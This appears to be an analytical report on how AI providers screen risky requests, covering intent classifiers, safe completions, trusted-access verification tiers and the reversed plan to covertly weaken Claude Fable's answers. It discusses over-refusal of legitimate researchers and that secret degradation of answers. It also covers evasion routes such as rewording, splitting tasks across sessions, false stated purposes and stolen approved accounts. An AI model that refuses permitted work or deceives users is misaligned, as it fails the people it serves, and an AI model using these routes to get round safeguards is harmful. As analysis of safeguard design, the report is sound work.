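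These results come from models that are now several generations old, and the test included few hard cases, where a query could plausibly have come from either a pharmacologist or a poisoner. The harmless queries covered common topics in chemistry and biology, while the malicious ones were deliberately written to be risky. When the team removed the written principles from the prompt, harmlessness dropped noticeably, which suggests that much of SciGuard's safety came from rules about content rather than insight into motives. He and colleagues acknowledge that SciGuard's judgements depend partly on what users tell it, and that users may be lying.

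### Judging the action instead of the motive

*ChemGuard-MS*, published in November 2026, presents a system of the same name that considers the molecule separately from what the user wants to do with it. A small language model sorts each request into one of four classes: descriptive (what a compound is or does), protective (how to handle it safely), transformative (how to make or change it), and acquisition (how to get it). The researchers call this classifying intent, but the classes describe actions, and someone can want to make a compound for good or bad reasons.

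Another part of the system assesses the compound, because general-purpose screeners may not distinguish one compound from another. It checks official lists of controlled substances, compares the compound's structure and physical properties with those of listed ones, and predicts its effects on the body. In a small test with reworded requests, Llama Guard let through 74% of requests about risky compounds but only 66% of matching requests about the control compounds.

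The system then combines the two judgements as follows.

| What the user asks for | Compound flagged | Compound clear | Evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description or protection | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Making, changing or obtaining | Block | Allow | Hold for review |

An academic pretext might cause the action classifier to mislabel a request, so the system classifies each request twice, once in plain wording and once with an academic framing. It ignores the compound's status only if both classifications are descriptive or protective.

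The main test used 82 compounds that US authorities began to control after 2016 and 410 reference compounds, each combined with 64 request templates. The chemical predictions used data frozen at 2016.

| Request | Number | Blocked | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make, change or obtain a risky compound | 2,624 | 93.9% | 6.1% | 0% |
| Make, change or obtain a reference compound | 13,120 | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
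| Describe any compound or protect against it | 15,744 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 98.3% |

The system let none of the risky operations through, but it stopped or delayed a quarter of the operations on reference compounds. Most of these delays happened because it could not confirm a compound's identity or source. Better records could reduce them without weakening the screen. All the descriptive requests it held came from two templates, one about an approval form for acquiring samples and one about editing a text. Both contain words like those in a request to make or buy something.

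These percentages probably overstate the system's performance. The researchers had seen the templates' wording during development, and they simulated the laboratory tools. Working chemists will phrase their requests in ways the templates don't cover.

Even so, sorting by action improves on blocking a whole subject, because it lets a student learn what a nerve agent does and a cleaner learn how to handle a spill. But the improvement comes from a finer rule about content. The venom question has a descriptive part, which components make blood pressure crash, and an operational part, how to separate them. The system would treat a pharmacologist and a poisoner alike on both.

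### When two people send the same words

A screener that sees only a piece of text has to treat everyone who sends that text the same way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the problem precise. In terms of odds, it says:

odds of harmful intent after reading the text = odds before × (chance that a person who means harm would send this text ÷ chance that anyone else would)

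If a poisoner and a pharmacologist are equally likely to send the venom question, the fraction equals 1, and reading the question doesn't change the odds that the sender is a poisoner. A better model can estimate the fraction more accurately but can't change it, because the fraction depends on how people behave.

This argument applies fully only to text that people with harmful and harmless purposes are equally likely to send, and plenty of text is more revealing. Hardly anyone with a harmless purpose asks an assistant how to poison a particular relative without getting caught. A screener can also gather evidence from earlier messages, attached files, the account's history or the user's replies to questions. Each new item multiplies the odds by another fraction, and helps to the extent that people who mean harm differ from everyone else on it.

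Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on accounts that the company investigated, describes a procurement manager in Russia who used Claude to write requests for quotes, prepare tender documents and look up suppliers. Anthropic says that each request seemed "individually mundane". But the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, and these described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Someone who read only the requests for quotes would have missed this purpose, which was written down elsewhere in the account.

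Context helps most against people who do not expect anyone to look at it, since others can keep the revealing parts separate. In another case from the same report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from a user in Iran who was building spying software. The safeguards worked less consistently once the user divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

### What a question can reveal when lying is free

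The obvious way to get more context is to ask the user. Zheng and colleagues simulated 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns to test what happens when users explain themselves. In some, the user gave a harmless reason for the question. For example, a user who had asked how to impersonate a celebrity online explained that it was for a marketing course. In others, the user only complained, rephrased the question or made small talk.

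Explaining worked much better than insisting. Models supplied between 37.0% and 75.2% of the checklist to users who explained, and between 15.3% and 49.6% to the rest. The explanations also led to riskier answers, though how much riskier varied widely between models. The researchers rated the worst answer in each conversation on a scale where 1 is harmless and 4 or more is harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5's average rating rose from 1.5 to 2.1, while the share of the checklist it supplied rose from 20% to 50%. The average for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open Chinese model, rose from 1.5 to 3.9.

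This study simulated only honest users. A liar could type the same sentences and get the same answers, so the figures also measure how much a liar could gain. They show that explanations are useful to honest people and that models act on them, but not that models can tell a true explanation from a false one.

A stated purpose might even count slightly against the person who gives it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of honest users volunteer a reason for their question, while 90% of misusers do because they expect suspicion. A volunteered reason would then triple the odds of harmful intent. If the screener asks everyone for a reason, nearly everyone will give a harmless one, so the reason will barely change the odds.

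Asking users about their purpose can still catch those who do not think to lie. Anthropic notes that openly malicious people are often not very sophisticated. Catching them has some value, particularly if a capable assistant could make up for their lack of skill.

Detailed follow-up questions make lying harder. A pharmacologist can easily say which receptor their project targets and what the last experiment showed, while an impostor has to invent answers that fit together. A human expert would test a stranger in roughly this way, but the method works less well in a chat window, because the impostor can ask another AI assistant for a convincing reply. An honest first-year student might also fail the test.

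The most dependable benefit of asking is that it can narrow the request. If the pharmacologist wants a history of how captopril was developed, the assistant can provide that without explaining how to separate the venom. This also protects against liars, because a poisoner who tells the same story gets the same history. But the protection then comes from limiting the answer, without the screener judging anyone's motives.

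### Scientists whose purpose nobody could establish

The best public evidence on how hard it is to establish intent comes from the biology section of Anthropic's September 2026 report. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons:

- Researchers wanted help with a grant application to study changes that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute.
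- A researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
- A customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system. The whole job took about an hour.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a program for optimising them, with the declared aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. The catalogue also covered molecules that cause paralysis.
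- A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic's classifiers blocked the chikungunya requests and kept the bird flu work on the company's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose help Anthropic describes as mainly clerical. The smallpox-related application got through because it focused on weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus. The venom and toxin projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic says this was by design, because that classifier is meant to keep novices away from information about known weapons.

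Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but it does not claim that any of these people meant harm. It describes them as "working scientists" and withholds their names, institutions and countries to protect them. Anthropic said it banned the researchers in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from places where the company does not offer it.

The company also examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable potential for misuse.

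Much of what made the five cases suspicious lay outside any single request. Anthropic's investigators noticed the military affiliation, the disguised locations and the deliberately vague reports. None of these signs proves what the person intended. A scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to disguise their location to use Claude for anything, including work on a cure. Someone might write vague progress reports to hide work on a weapon or to protect an unpublished discovery. Anthropic withholds the details, so outsiders cannot check how it weighed these signs.

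A screener with a perfect lie detector could still be misled by people who do not know what their work is for. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A screener that asked one of them about the purpose of an experiment would have received an honest and reassuring answer, even though the people running the programme intended the work for weapons.

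Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use fields, and so cannot allow all the beneficial work while stopping all the harmful work. The company says the only safe course is to offer its strongest biology capabilities through trusted access. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which runs trusted access programmes, but its claim about intent is convincing. Human investigators with access to thousands of messages could not establish what these scientists were ultimately working towards, and a screener usually has one conversation and a few seconds.

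### Judging only what the answer would enable

If a screener cannot tell who means harm, it could judge a request only by what the answer would let someone do. OpenAI took this approach when it trained GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using two prompts about setting off a firework composition from a distance. Both ask for the same technical details, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other begins by asking how to light the material. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to refuse based on apparent intent, answered the first in full and refused the second. Anyone could therefore get the details by wording the request as an engineering problem.

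Safe completion replaces the choice between answering and refusing with three options. The model learns to answer fully when that would be harmless, to give a limited answer when the details would be dangerous, and to refuse and suggest safer alternatives when even a limited answer would do harm. For questions about wrongdoing, OpenAI's test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work, for example, gets a broad overview of well-known methods.

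During training, each answer earns a reward:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a complete answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a useful overview without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. Because the safety score can take intermediate values, a minor lapse also lowers the reward less than a serious one.

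Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of safe completion by training two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, although those two differ in many other ways. The tests used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on other prompts. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

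GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of its unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In a separate test, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's rules compared answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of cases, the other answer more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest.

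OpenAI still considers intent when a user states a wish to do harm. If a user says that they want to blow up a building, for example, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to anyone else. This exception makes sense because people have an obvious reason to lie about having a harmless purpose but very little reason to invent a harmful one.

Safe completion is a way of training the assistant, but a separate screener can apply the same principle, as OpenAI's safety reasoner does. This disadvantages people who need the details. A pharmacologist and a poisoner who asked the venom question would probably both get a good overview without a method for separating the components. The overview would be of some use to the pharmacologist, but not enough to run the experiment.

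### How well partial answers hold up

Safe completion works only if models can leave out the dangerous part. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested this on 20 models from several companies. They wrote 115 sets of prompts in which the task stays the same but the wording makes the purpose seem harmless, unclear or malicious. They added four paraphrases of each unclear prompt. The topics ranged from hazardous substances and hacking to fraud and harassment.

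Small changes in wording often changed the result. On average, a model gave safe answers to all five versions of an unclear prompt in only 53% of cases, unsafe answers to all five in 21%, and a mix of the two in 25%. A persistent user could therefore often get an unsafe answer by rewording the question.

The researchers also found that when a model stayed on the risky topic but kept its answer general, graders judged the answer unsafe 58% of the time, compared with 19% when it turned the request into a safer task and helped with that in detail. A general answer can still reveal which weak point to attack. Graders judged direct answers to the original request unsafe slightly less often than general ones, at 52%. Models may tend to give general answers to the most dangerous prompts, in which case the comparison exaggerates how risky general answers are.

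These rates are rough because another AI model did the grading, and in a check on dual-use answers its harm scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 on a 0-to-3 scale. Still, the results show a weakness in how models carry out safe completion. Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the unclear prompts it had answered unsafely. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model trained on safe completions, often answered that it should limit its response or refuse, even though it had just failed to do so. A separate screener that reads the finished answer could catch some of these failures.

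The test also shows the problem with trusting a stated purpose. A full answer to the harmless version of a prompt counts as a success if the graders consider the answer safe. Someone who plans to misuse the information and knows this can send the harmless version.

### What users make of full and partial refusals

A screen that annoys honest users will push them towards less careful assistants, so their reactions matter. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to imagine having a harmless or malicious reason for a question and then rate an assistant's response. For example, they might imagine wanting classic jokes, either for a light-hearted book or to offend people. The response was a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a suggestion of a safer topic, a partial answer or a full answer.

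Across 3,840 ratings, people liked full answers best. Partial answers came next, and lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive people were assigned to play made almost no difference. Ratings depended most on whether the response matched what the person had expected.

Zheng and colleagues argue that designers should put more effort into writing good refusals and less into detecting intent. But every kind of refusal in their study scored below a full answer, so honest users would be noticeably happier if the screener recognised them as honest. The participants were playing roles in single exchanges, and asking for a joke is very different from asking about nerve agents, so the results are weak evidence of how a virologist would feel after a week of blocked requests.

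The partial answers that people liked in this study may also be unsafe. They gave general information on the user's topic, and Uppaal and colleagues found similar answers unsafe more than half the time. They were also deliberately vague and did not indicate that anything was missing, whereas GPT-5's answer to the firework prompt stated which details it would not give. The vaguer style may be more pleasant to read, but a pharmacologist could mistake an incomplete method for a complete one and use it in the laboratory.

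## The view that access should depend on who is asking

A pharmacologist can prove that they work for a drug company, even if they cannot prove to a chat assistant that their intentions are good. Supporters of identity-based access would therefore keep the screener strict for the general public and loosen it for people and organisations the provider has checked in advance.

Bayes' rule shows what the check adds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 who asks the venom question means harm, and that 20% of the honest askers can prove they work in drug research but only 1% of those who mean harm can. Passing the check multiplies the odds of harmful intent by 0.01 ÷ 0.20, or one-twentieth, lowering them to about one in two million. The wording of the question couldn't lower the odds this way, because anyone can type it.

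Failing the check is very weak evidence against a person, since it multiplies the odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A strict default would still refuse everyone who fails, including 80% of the honest askers.

Verified users are also easier to hold to account. They have given their names, accepted terms and stated what they want the model for. Asking about purpose differs from judging intent because the provider keeps the answer and can compare it with what the user later does. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, restricts the approval to the uses described in the application. If the account's activity falls outside them, Anthropic can narrow the approval or revoke it.

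### One model under two sets of safeguards

The public and restricted versions of an AI system can differ very little. Anthropic's Fable, which is public, and Mythos, which is restricted, are the same model. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 launch announcement, Fable 5.1 can look for flaws in software, but its screener sends requests to do penetration testing, write exploits or scan compiled programs to a weaker Opus model. Approved users can make many of these requests to Mythos.

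The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also cost the same. On a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. An average like this doesn't show how much the restriction's effect varies by field, since a virologist would notice it every day and an astronomer probably never would.

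Because the restrictions apply to the account, not the model, Anthropic can loosen them for a new group without training anything. It also means that someone who takes over an approved account gets whatever that account has unlocked.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Classifiers looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2. Users who lost access this way could get it back by verifying their identity, though OpenAI hoped that very few would need to. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that joining would not suit everyone and said the company planned to move, in most cases, from checks on whole accounts to checks on single requests.

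The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and for controlled research into new flaws. Ordinary users can ask for code reviews and help with patches without joining either tier.

Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Blue. OpenAI may ask for details of the organisation, its security skills and the work it plans to do. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Applicants must be adults, and buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

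Individuals also have to secure their accounts before they can begin the identity check. OpenAI requires a paid plan, a setting called Advanced Account Security and at least one physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in secret nobody can copy. When a user registers a new key, OpenAI uses signed information from the device to check its model. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. A user who later has no qualifying key can lose approval and have to verify their identity again.

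After approval, an organisation's administrator still has to enable Daybreak for chosen people or projects, and users of OpenAI's Codex coding app then switch it on for a request. They may use it only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass the access on to customers. Some blocks and refusals remain even in the Red tier.

The benefit also depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require Red, for which individuals cannot apply. On OpenAI's strongest models, an independent researcher who passes every check therefore faces the same safeguards as the general public. Organisations with Red access can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval, and organisations can connect their own software to it only from approved internet addresses.

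### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model to a selected group of organisations. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the model would go to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in over fifteen countries, bringing the total to roughly 200.

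Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first loosened safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, 2026, Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers, added Mythos to each and began moving Glasswing members into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the tiers.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
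|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether reported flaws are real | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

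An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work, and organisations confirm that they have certain protections.

Red Team Access requires more evidence. A company's internal testing team must document the company's security programme, name its leader and show professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report. An outside testing firm can offer an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued software flaw. Anthropic prefers records it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

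These checks address the problem that a penetration tester and a criminal take the same technical steps. But they establish only that the team is real and does this kind of work. The internal team confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and Anthropic mostly has to take its word. Anthropic would therefore have trouble telling a professional tester who attacked a company without permission from one who had it.

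Approved users still face limits. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme loosens only cybersecurity safeguards, so the biology screen would still apply to a penetration tester who asked Mythos the venom question. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' activity to check for misuse.

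On their programme pages, neither company says how many applications it receives or what share it approves. The Glasswing totals count only the organisations Anthropic admitted, not those it turned away, so it is impossible to say how often these checks exclude honest people.

### Access for biologists

Biologists have had to wait longer. In late August 2026, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. A laboratory head had to verify their position at an academic or nonprofit institution and could then add the rest of the laboratory. Although Anthropic knew where these scientists worked, biologists and chemists still had to use Opus models for their research, without the company's strongest biology capabilities.

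Anthropic worked with the US government to set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which has enrolled its first participants. The program offers Mythos with safeguards suited to professional research and development, and leaves the other safeguards in place. Life scientists can now apply, but Anthropic's announcements do not specify what evidence they need or exactly which research the program unlocks and which it still blocks.

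OpenAI has one programme for using its main models in biology and a separate one for GPT-Rosalind, a model for advanced life sciences research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the terms of the first, which is open only to organisations. They must prove who they are and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines and treatments, public health work and supervised teaching.

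OpenAI also asks about the institution's controls. Applicants confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, periodically review who has access, and have a named person who watches for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. False information on the form is a breach of contract. A pharmacologist at a drug company could meet these conditions fairly easily, but a retired one with the same knowledge and question could not.

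### Letting trust move the threshold

Tiers are a coarse way to use identity, since everyone in a tier gets the same treatment. A provider can make finer adjustments with account trust signals, which are facts about an account that make misuse seem more or less likely. OpenAI and Anthropic both adjust their screening this way. Neither has said much about which signals it uses, presumably because a list would show attackers how to make an account look trustworthy.

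The simplest method is to move the classifier's threshold. In the earlier example of a request passing through Anthropic's cascade, the pharmacologist's question scored −0.24 and the system flagged anything above zero. If the provider lowered the threshold to −0.5 for accounts that look risky and raised it to 1 for verified ones, the same question would be flagged on a risky account, while a verified researcher could ask something considerably more alarming without interruption. The classifier would still score the text the same way for everyone, so the provider would be accepting more misses from people it trusts in return for fewer false positives.

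Hu, Dong and Huang (2024), in *Trust-Oriented Adaptive Guardrails for Large Language Models*, worked out a more detailed version. Their system gives each user a trust score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold that rises with the danger of the query. The score combines what third parties vouch for with how the user has behaved:

trust score = η × third-party score + (1 − η) × behaviour score

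The weight η depends mainly on how much authority the third party has. The behaviour score is

(*a* + *w* × *c* + 1) ÷ (*a* + *n* × *b* + 2)

where *a* and *b* count the user's recent safe and unsafe messages, with older ones counting for less. The consistency score *c* measures how closely the current request resembles earlier ones, and *w* is its weight. The penalty *n* makes one unsafe message count for more than one safe message, since trust is easier to lose than to gain. With a single third party, the third-party score is that party's rating of the user multiplied by the relevance of the user's field to the question.

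Suppose the pharmacologist has sent 20 safe messages and one unsafe one, with *c* = 0.9, *w* = 1 and *n* = 3. The behaviour score is (20 + 0.9 + 1) ÷ (20 + 3 + 2), or about 0.88. A university rates the pharmacologist at 0.95 and the field's relevance to venom is 0.9, which gives a third-party score of about 0.86. If η is 0.7, the trust score is also about 0.86.

In an example about explosives, Hu and colleagues set a threshold of 0.8 for basic principles and 0.95 for detailed instructions. With the same thresholds for venom, the pharmacologist would get a general account of how to separate the components but not the full method. Five more unsafe messages would lower the behaviour score to about 0.55. If that is below the minimum the system requires, η falls to zero, the university's assurance no longer counts, and the pharmacologist loses access to the general account too.

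Hu and colleagues tested the system on 520 harmful prompts and 3,000 safe ones. It let trusted experts ask 97.5% of the sensitive questions in their own field and only 0.8% of those outside it. GPT-4 allowed 27.2% and 3.1% respectively, even though the researchers told it the user was an expert. The first version of Llama Guard allowed 96.3% and 89.9%, so it hardly distinguished between fields.

The users in this test were synthetic profiles with simulated ratings, because the researchers could not get real ones. The results show that a system can apply credentials selectively once it has them. The test did not measure whether real credentials predict good behaviour, which is the more important question for the most dangerous information. Hu and colleagues suggest that topics with catastrophic potential should require both a high score and a human expert's approval.

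### People without an institution behind them

Identity checks favour people whose employers can vouch for them, but people without such employers do much of the security work. Independent researchers find flaws for rewards, and volunteers maintain much widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the bottleneck in cybersecurity is now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws that models find. Shutting out people who could help with that work would leave more flaws for attackers to exploit.

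Anthropic replies that individuals can join Defense Access, which includes Mythos. This is a good answer for someone who analyses malware or confirms reported flaws. It is less helpful to a freelance penetration tester, because individuals cannot get Red Team Access. A small testing firm can qualify, but without accreditation or similar proof it must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers.

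Another way to include more people is to give them the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest arrangement, since a malicious user can try to steer the model. The company's Claude Security product runs Mythos on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but the customer cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This requires much less trust in the user, though a list of flaws would still be useful to an attacker who had stolen the code. It also works best for tasks with a fixed output, which a pharmacologist's research rarely has.

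Researchers outside the United States face a further barrier. Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations when it launched in September, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government over who else could have it. Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. It says its reasons for refusing applicants include an organisation's legal environment, such as the risk that the organisation could be forced to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region.

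These rules respond to a real danger, since a government could force an honest company to share what it has. But they also mean that a hospital's security team may have to use weaker tools because of the country it is in, regardless of the team's own conduct. The rules can also change suddenly. Export controls stopped access to Mythos 5 for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

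### Delays, mistakes and identity documents

A security team responding to a break-in cannot wait two weeks for approval. Anthropic reduces the problem by giving applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews their applications. Teams can also apply before they need the access. Rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days, but those whose circumstances have not changed may have no better evidence to offer.

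Mistakes can be hard to correct. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a complaint on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that OpenAI had rejected them even though they had passed the identity check. According to the reply they quoted, the programme did not support retries or appeals. The same user found Anthropic's process "very clear and smooth".

One complaint is weak evidence about a whole programme, but OpenAI has since apologised for removing access from a number of individual Blue accounts, which it attributed to a technical problem in verification. The affected users had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting their access back. OpenAI now sometimes offers another attempt after a failed check, but its support staff still cannot override a decision or explain the checks behind it, so a wrongly rejected applicant has little basis for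 contesting the decision.

The identity check has a drawback even when it works, because Anthropic's contractor Persona collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems, though it can view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Contracts restrict what the contractors may do with the data, and Anthropic sets how long they keep it. The forum complaint indicates that OpenAI has also used Persona.

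Leaving the documents with a specialist means fewer copies, and a specialist may protect them better than an AI company would. But it also puts the identities of many security researchers in one place, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Theft of face scans would be especially harmful because users can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. Some people, such as a researcher who reports flaws in a government's surveillance software, also have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous and won't apply, whatever the terms of a contract with Persona.

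### Stolen accounts and malicious insiders

Strict defaults make approved accounts more valuable to steal. The hardware keys that OpenAI requires are a strong defence, because a thief who tricks someone into revealing a password still lacks the device. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant sign-in, company-controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic for its two higher tiers. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access also accepts weaker sign-in methods and lets software connect with API keys, which are secret codes that identify the account. A stolen key works until it expires, which can take up to seven days.

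Behavioural scoring can miss a thief who takes over an account with a good record. In the worked example above, suppose a thief's first request is so unlike the pharmacologist's earlier ones that the consistency score falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The trust score falls only from 0.861 to 0.853, which is still above the lower threshold. Giving consistency more weight would help, but it would also penalise a researcher who starts a new project.

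A verified insider who means harm is harder still to stop, because their credentials are genuine. Background checks, which Anthropic requires of organisations in its two higher tiers, mainly catch people with a record. OpenAI's biology terms rely on colleagues to notice and report misuse, and colleagues know things about each other that no screener could. But colleagues are no safeguard if the institution itself is part of the plan. The scientists at Biopreparat had real qualifications and employers, and their supervisors would have vouched for them.

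A scoring system can make the problem worse. Under the formula from Hu and colleagues, a user backed by a top-ranked authority gets η = 1, so the trust score depends entirely on the third party and not on past behaviour. The formula also sets η to zero when behaviour is bad enough, but leaves unclear which rule applies to a top-ranked user who misbehaves. Hu and colleagues would limit the damage by making users verify their identity again after every ten high-risk interactions, but an insider with valid credentials would pass each time. The provider then has to rely on the content rules that apply in every tier and on monitoring what approved users do.

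## The view that screening gives its operators too much power

Critics of screening object to how much power content rules and monitoring give the provider. As they see it, a few companies decide what people may ask the most capable assistants. Parts of the rules are secret, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said much about which signals make an account look risky. Some decisions depend on a person's purpose, which Anthropic itself says a classifier can't reliably identify in highly technical fields. A researcher whose request is blocked has to appeal to the company that blocked it.

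Someone can hold this view without thinking that the companies act in bad faith. Companies can use the same method to build a classifier for almost any category that a person can describe in writing, so only the operator's restraint and pressure from outsiders keep a screener limited to weapons.

### From weapons to rival AI developers

Critics could point to Fable 5 as an example from its first day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists the subjects that trigger the new classifiers. They include cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but also distillation (copying a model by training another one on its answers) and work that would accelerate frontier AI development. The rule on distillation has a plausible safety purpose, because a copy could have much of Fable's ability and none of its safeguards. The rule on AI development covers subjects such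 as the software for training a model across many machines and the design of AI chips, which are harder to class with dangers such as nerve agents.

Anthropic says it worries that Claude could help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own but with weaker protections, though it is unsure how serious this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifiers enforce that prohibition.

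Under the original design, Anthropic would have made Fable's answers worse without the user knowing. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's passage describing this, which the company has since replaced. Rather than fall back to another model, Anthropic would have altered the prompt, pushed the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or applied a small set of retrained weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

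Those figures describe a burden that falls on very few organisations. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and each sent an average number of requests, then 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1) would have received a weakened answer. AI developers probably send far more requests than most customers, which would lower that share, but it would still be much higher than the share for all traffic.

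Secretly weakening an answer can also do more damage than refusing. An engineer who gets a refusal can look elsewhere, while one who gets subtly bad advice about a training run may act on it for weeks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a related worry that academics who benchmark models could have published measurements of a weakened Fable without realising it.

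The complaints came within hours, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports several of them. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly released models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the charge that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, said the imbalance of power would grow because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about the policy's effect on people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

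Neyshabur's fear probably goes beyond the rule as Anthropic wrote it, since the company said the vast majority of AI research would be unaffected. But a cancer researcher had no way to confirm this, because a poor answer from Fable would have looked the same whether the safeguard or an ordinary mistake had caused it.

Anthropic gave way within two days and apologised. Requests that trigger this classifier now fall back visibly to an Opus model, as they do with the other classifiers. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner. This argument is sound, because attackers do learn from refusals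 which cover stories fail. But the hidden version would also have kept honest users from finding out that they needed another tool.

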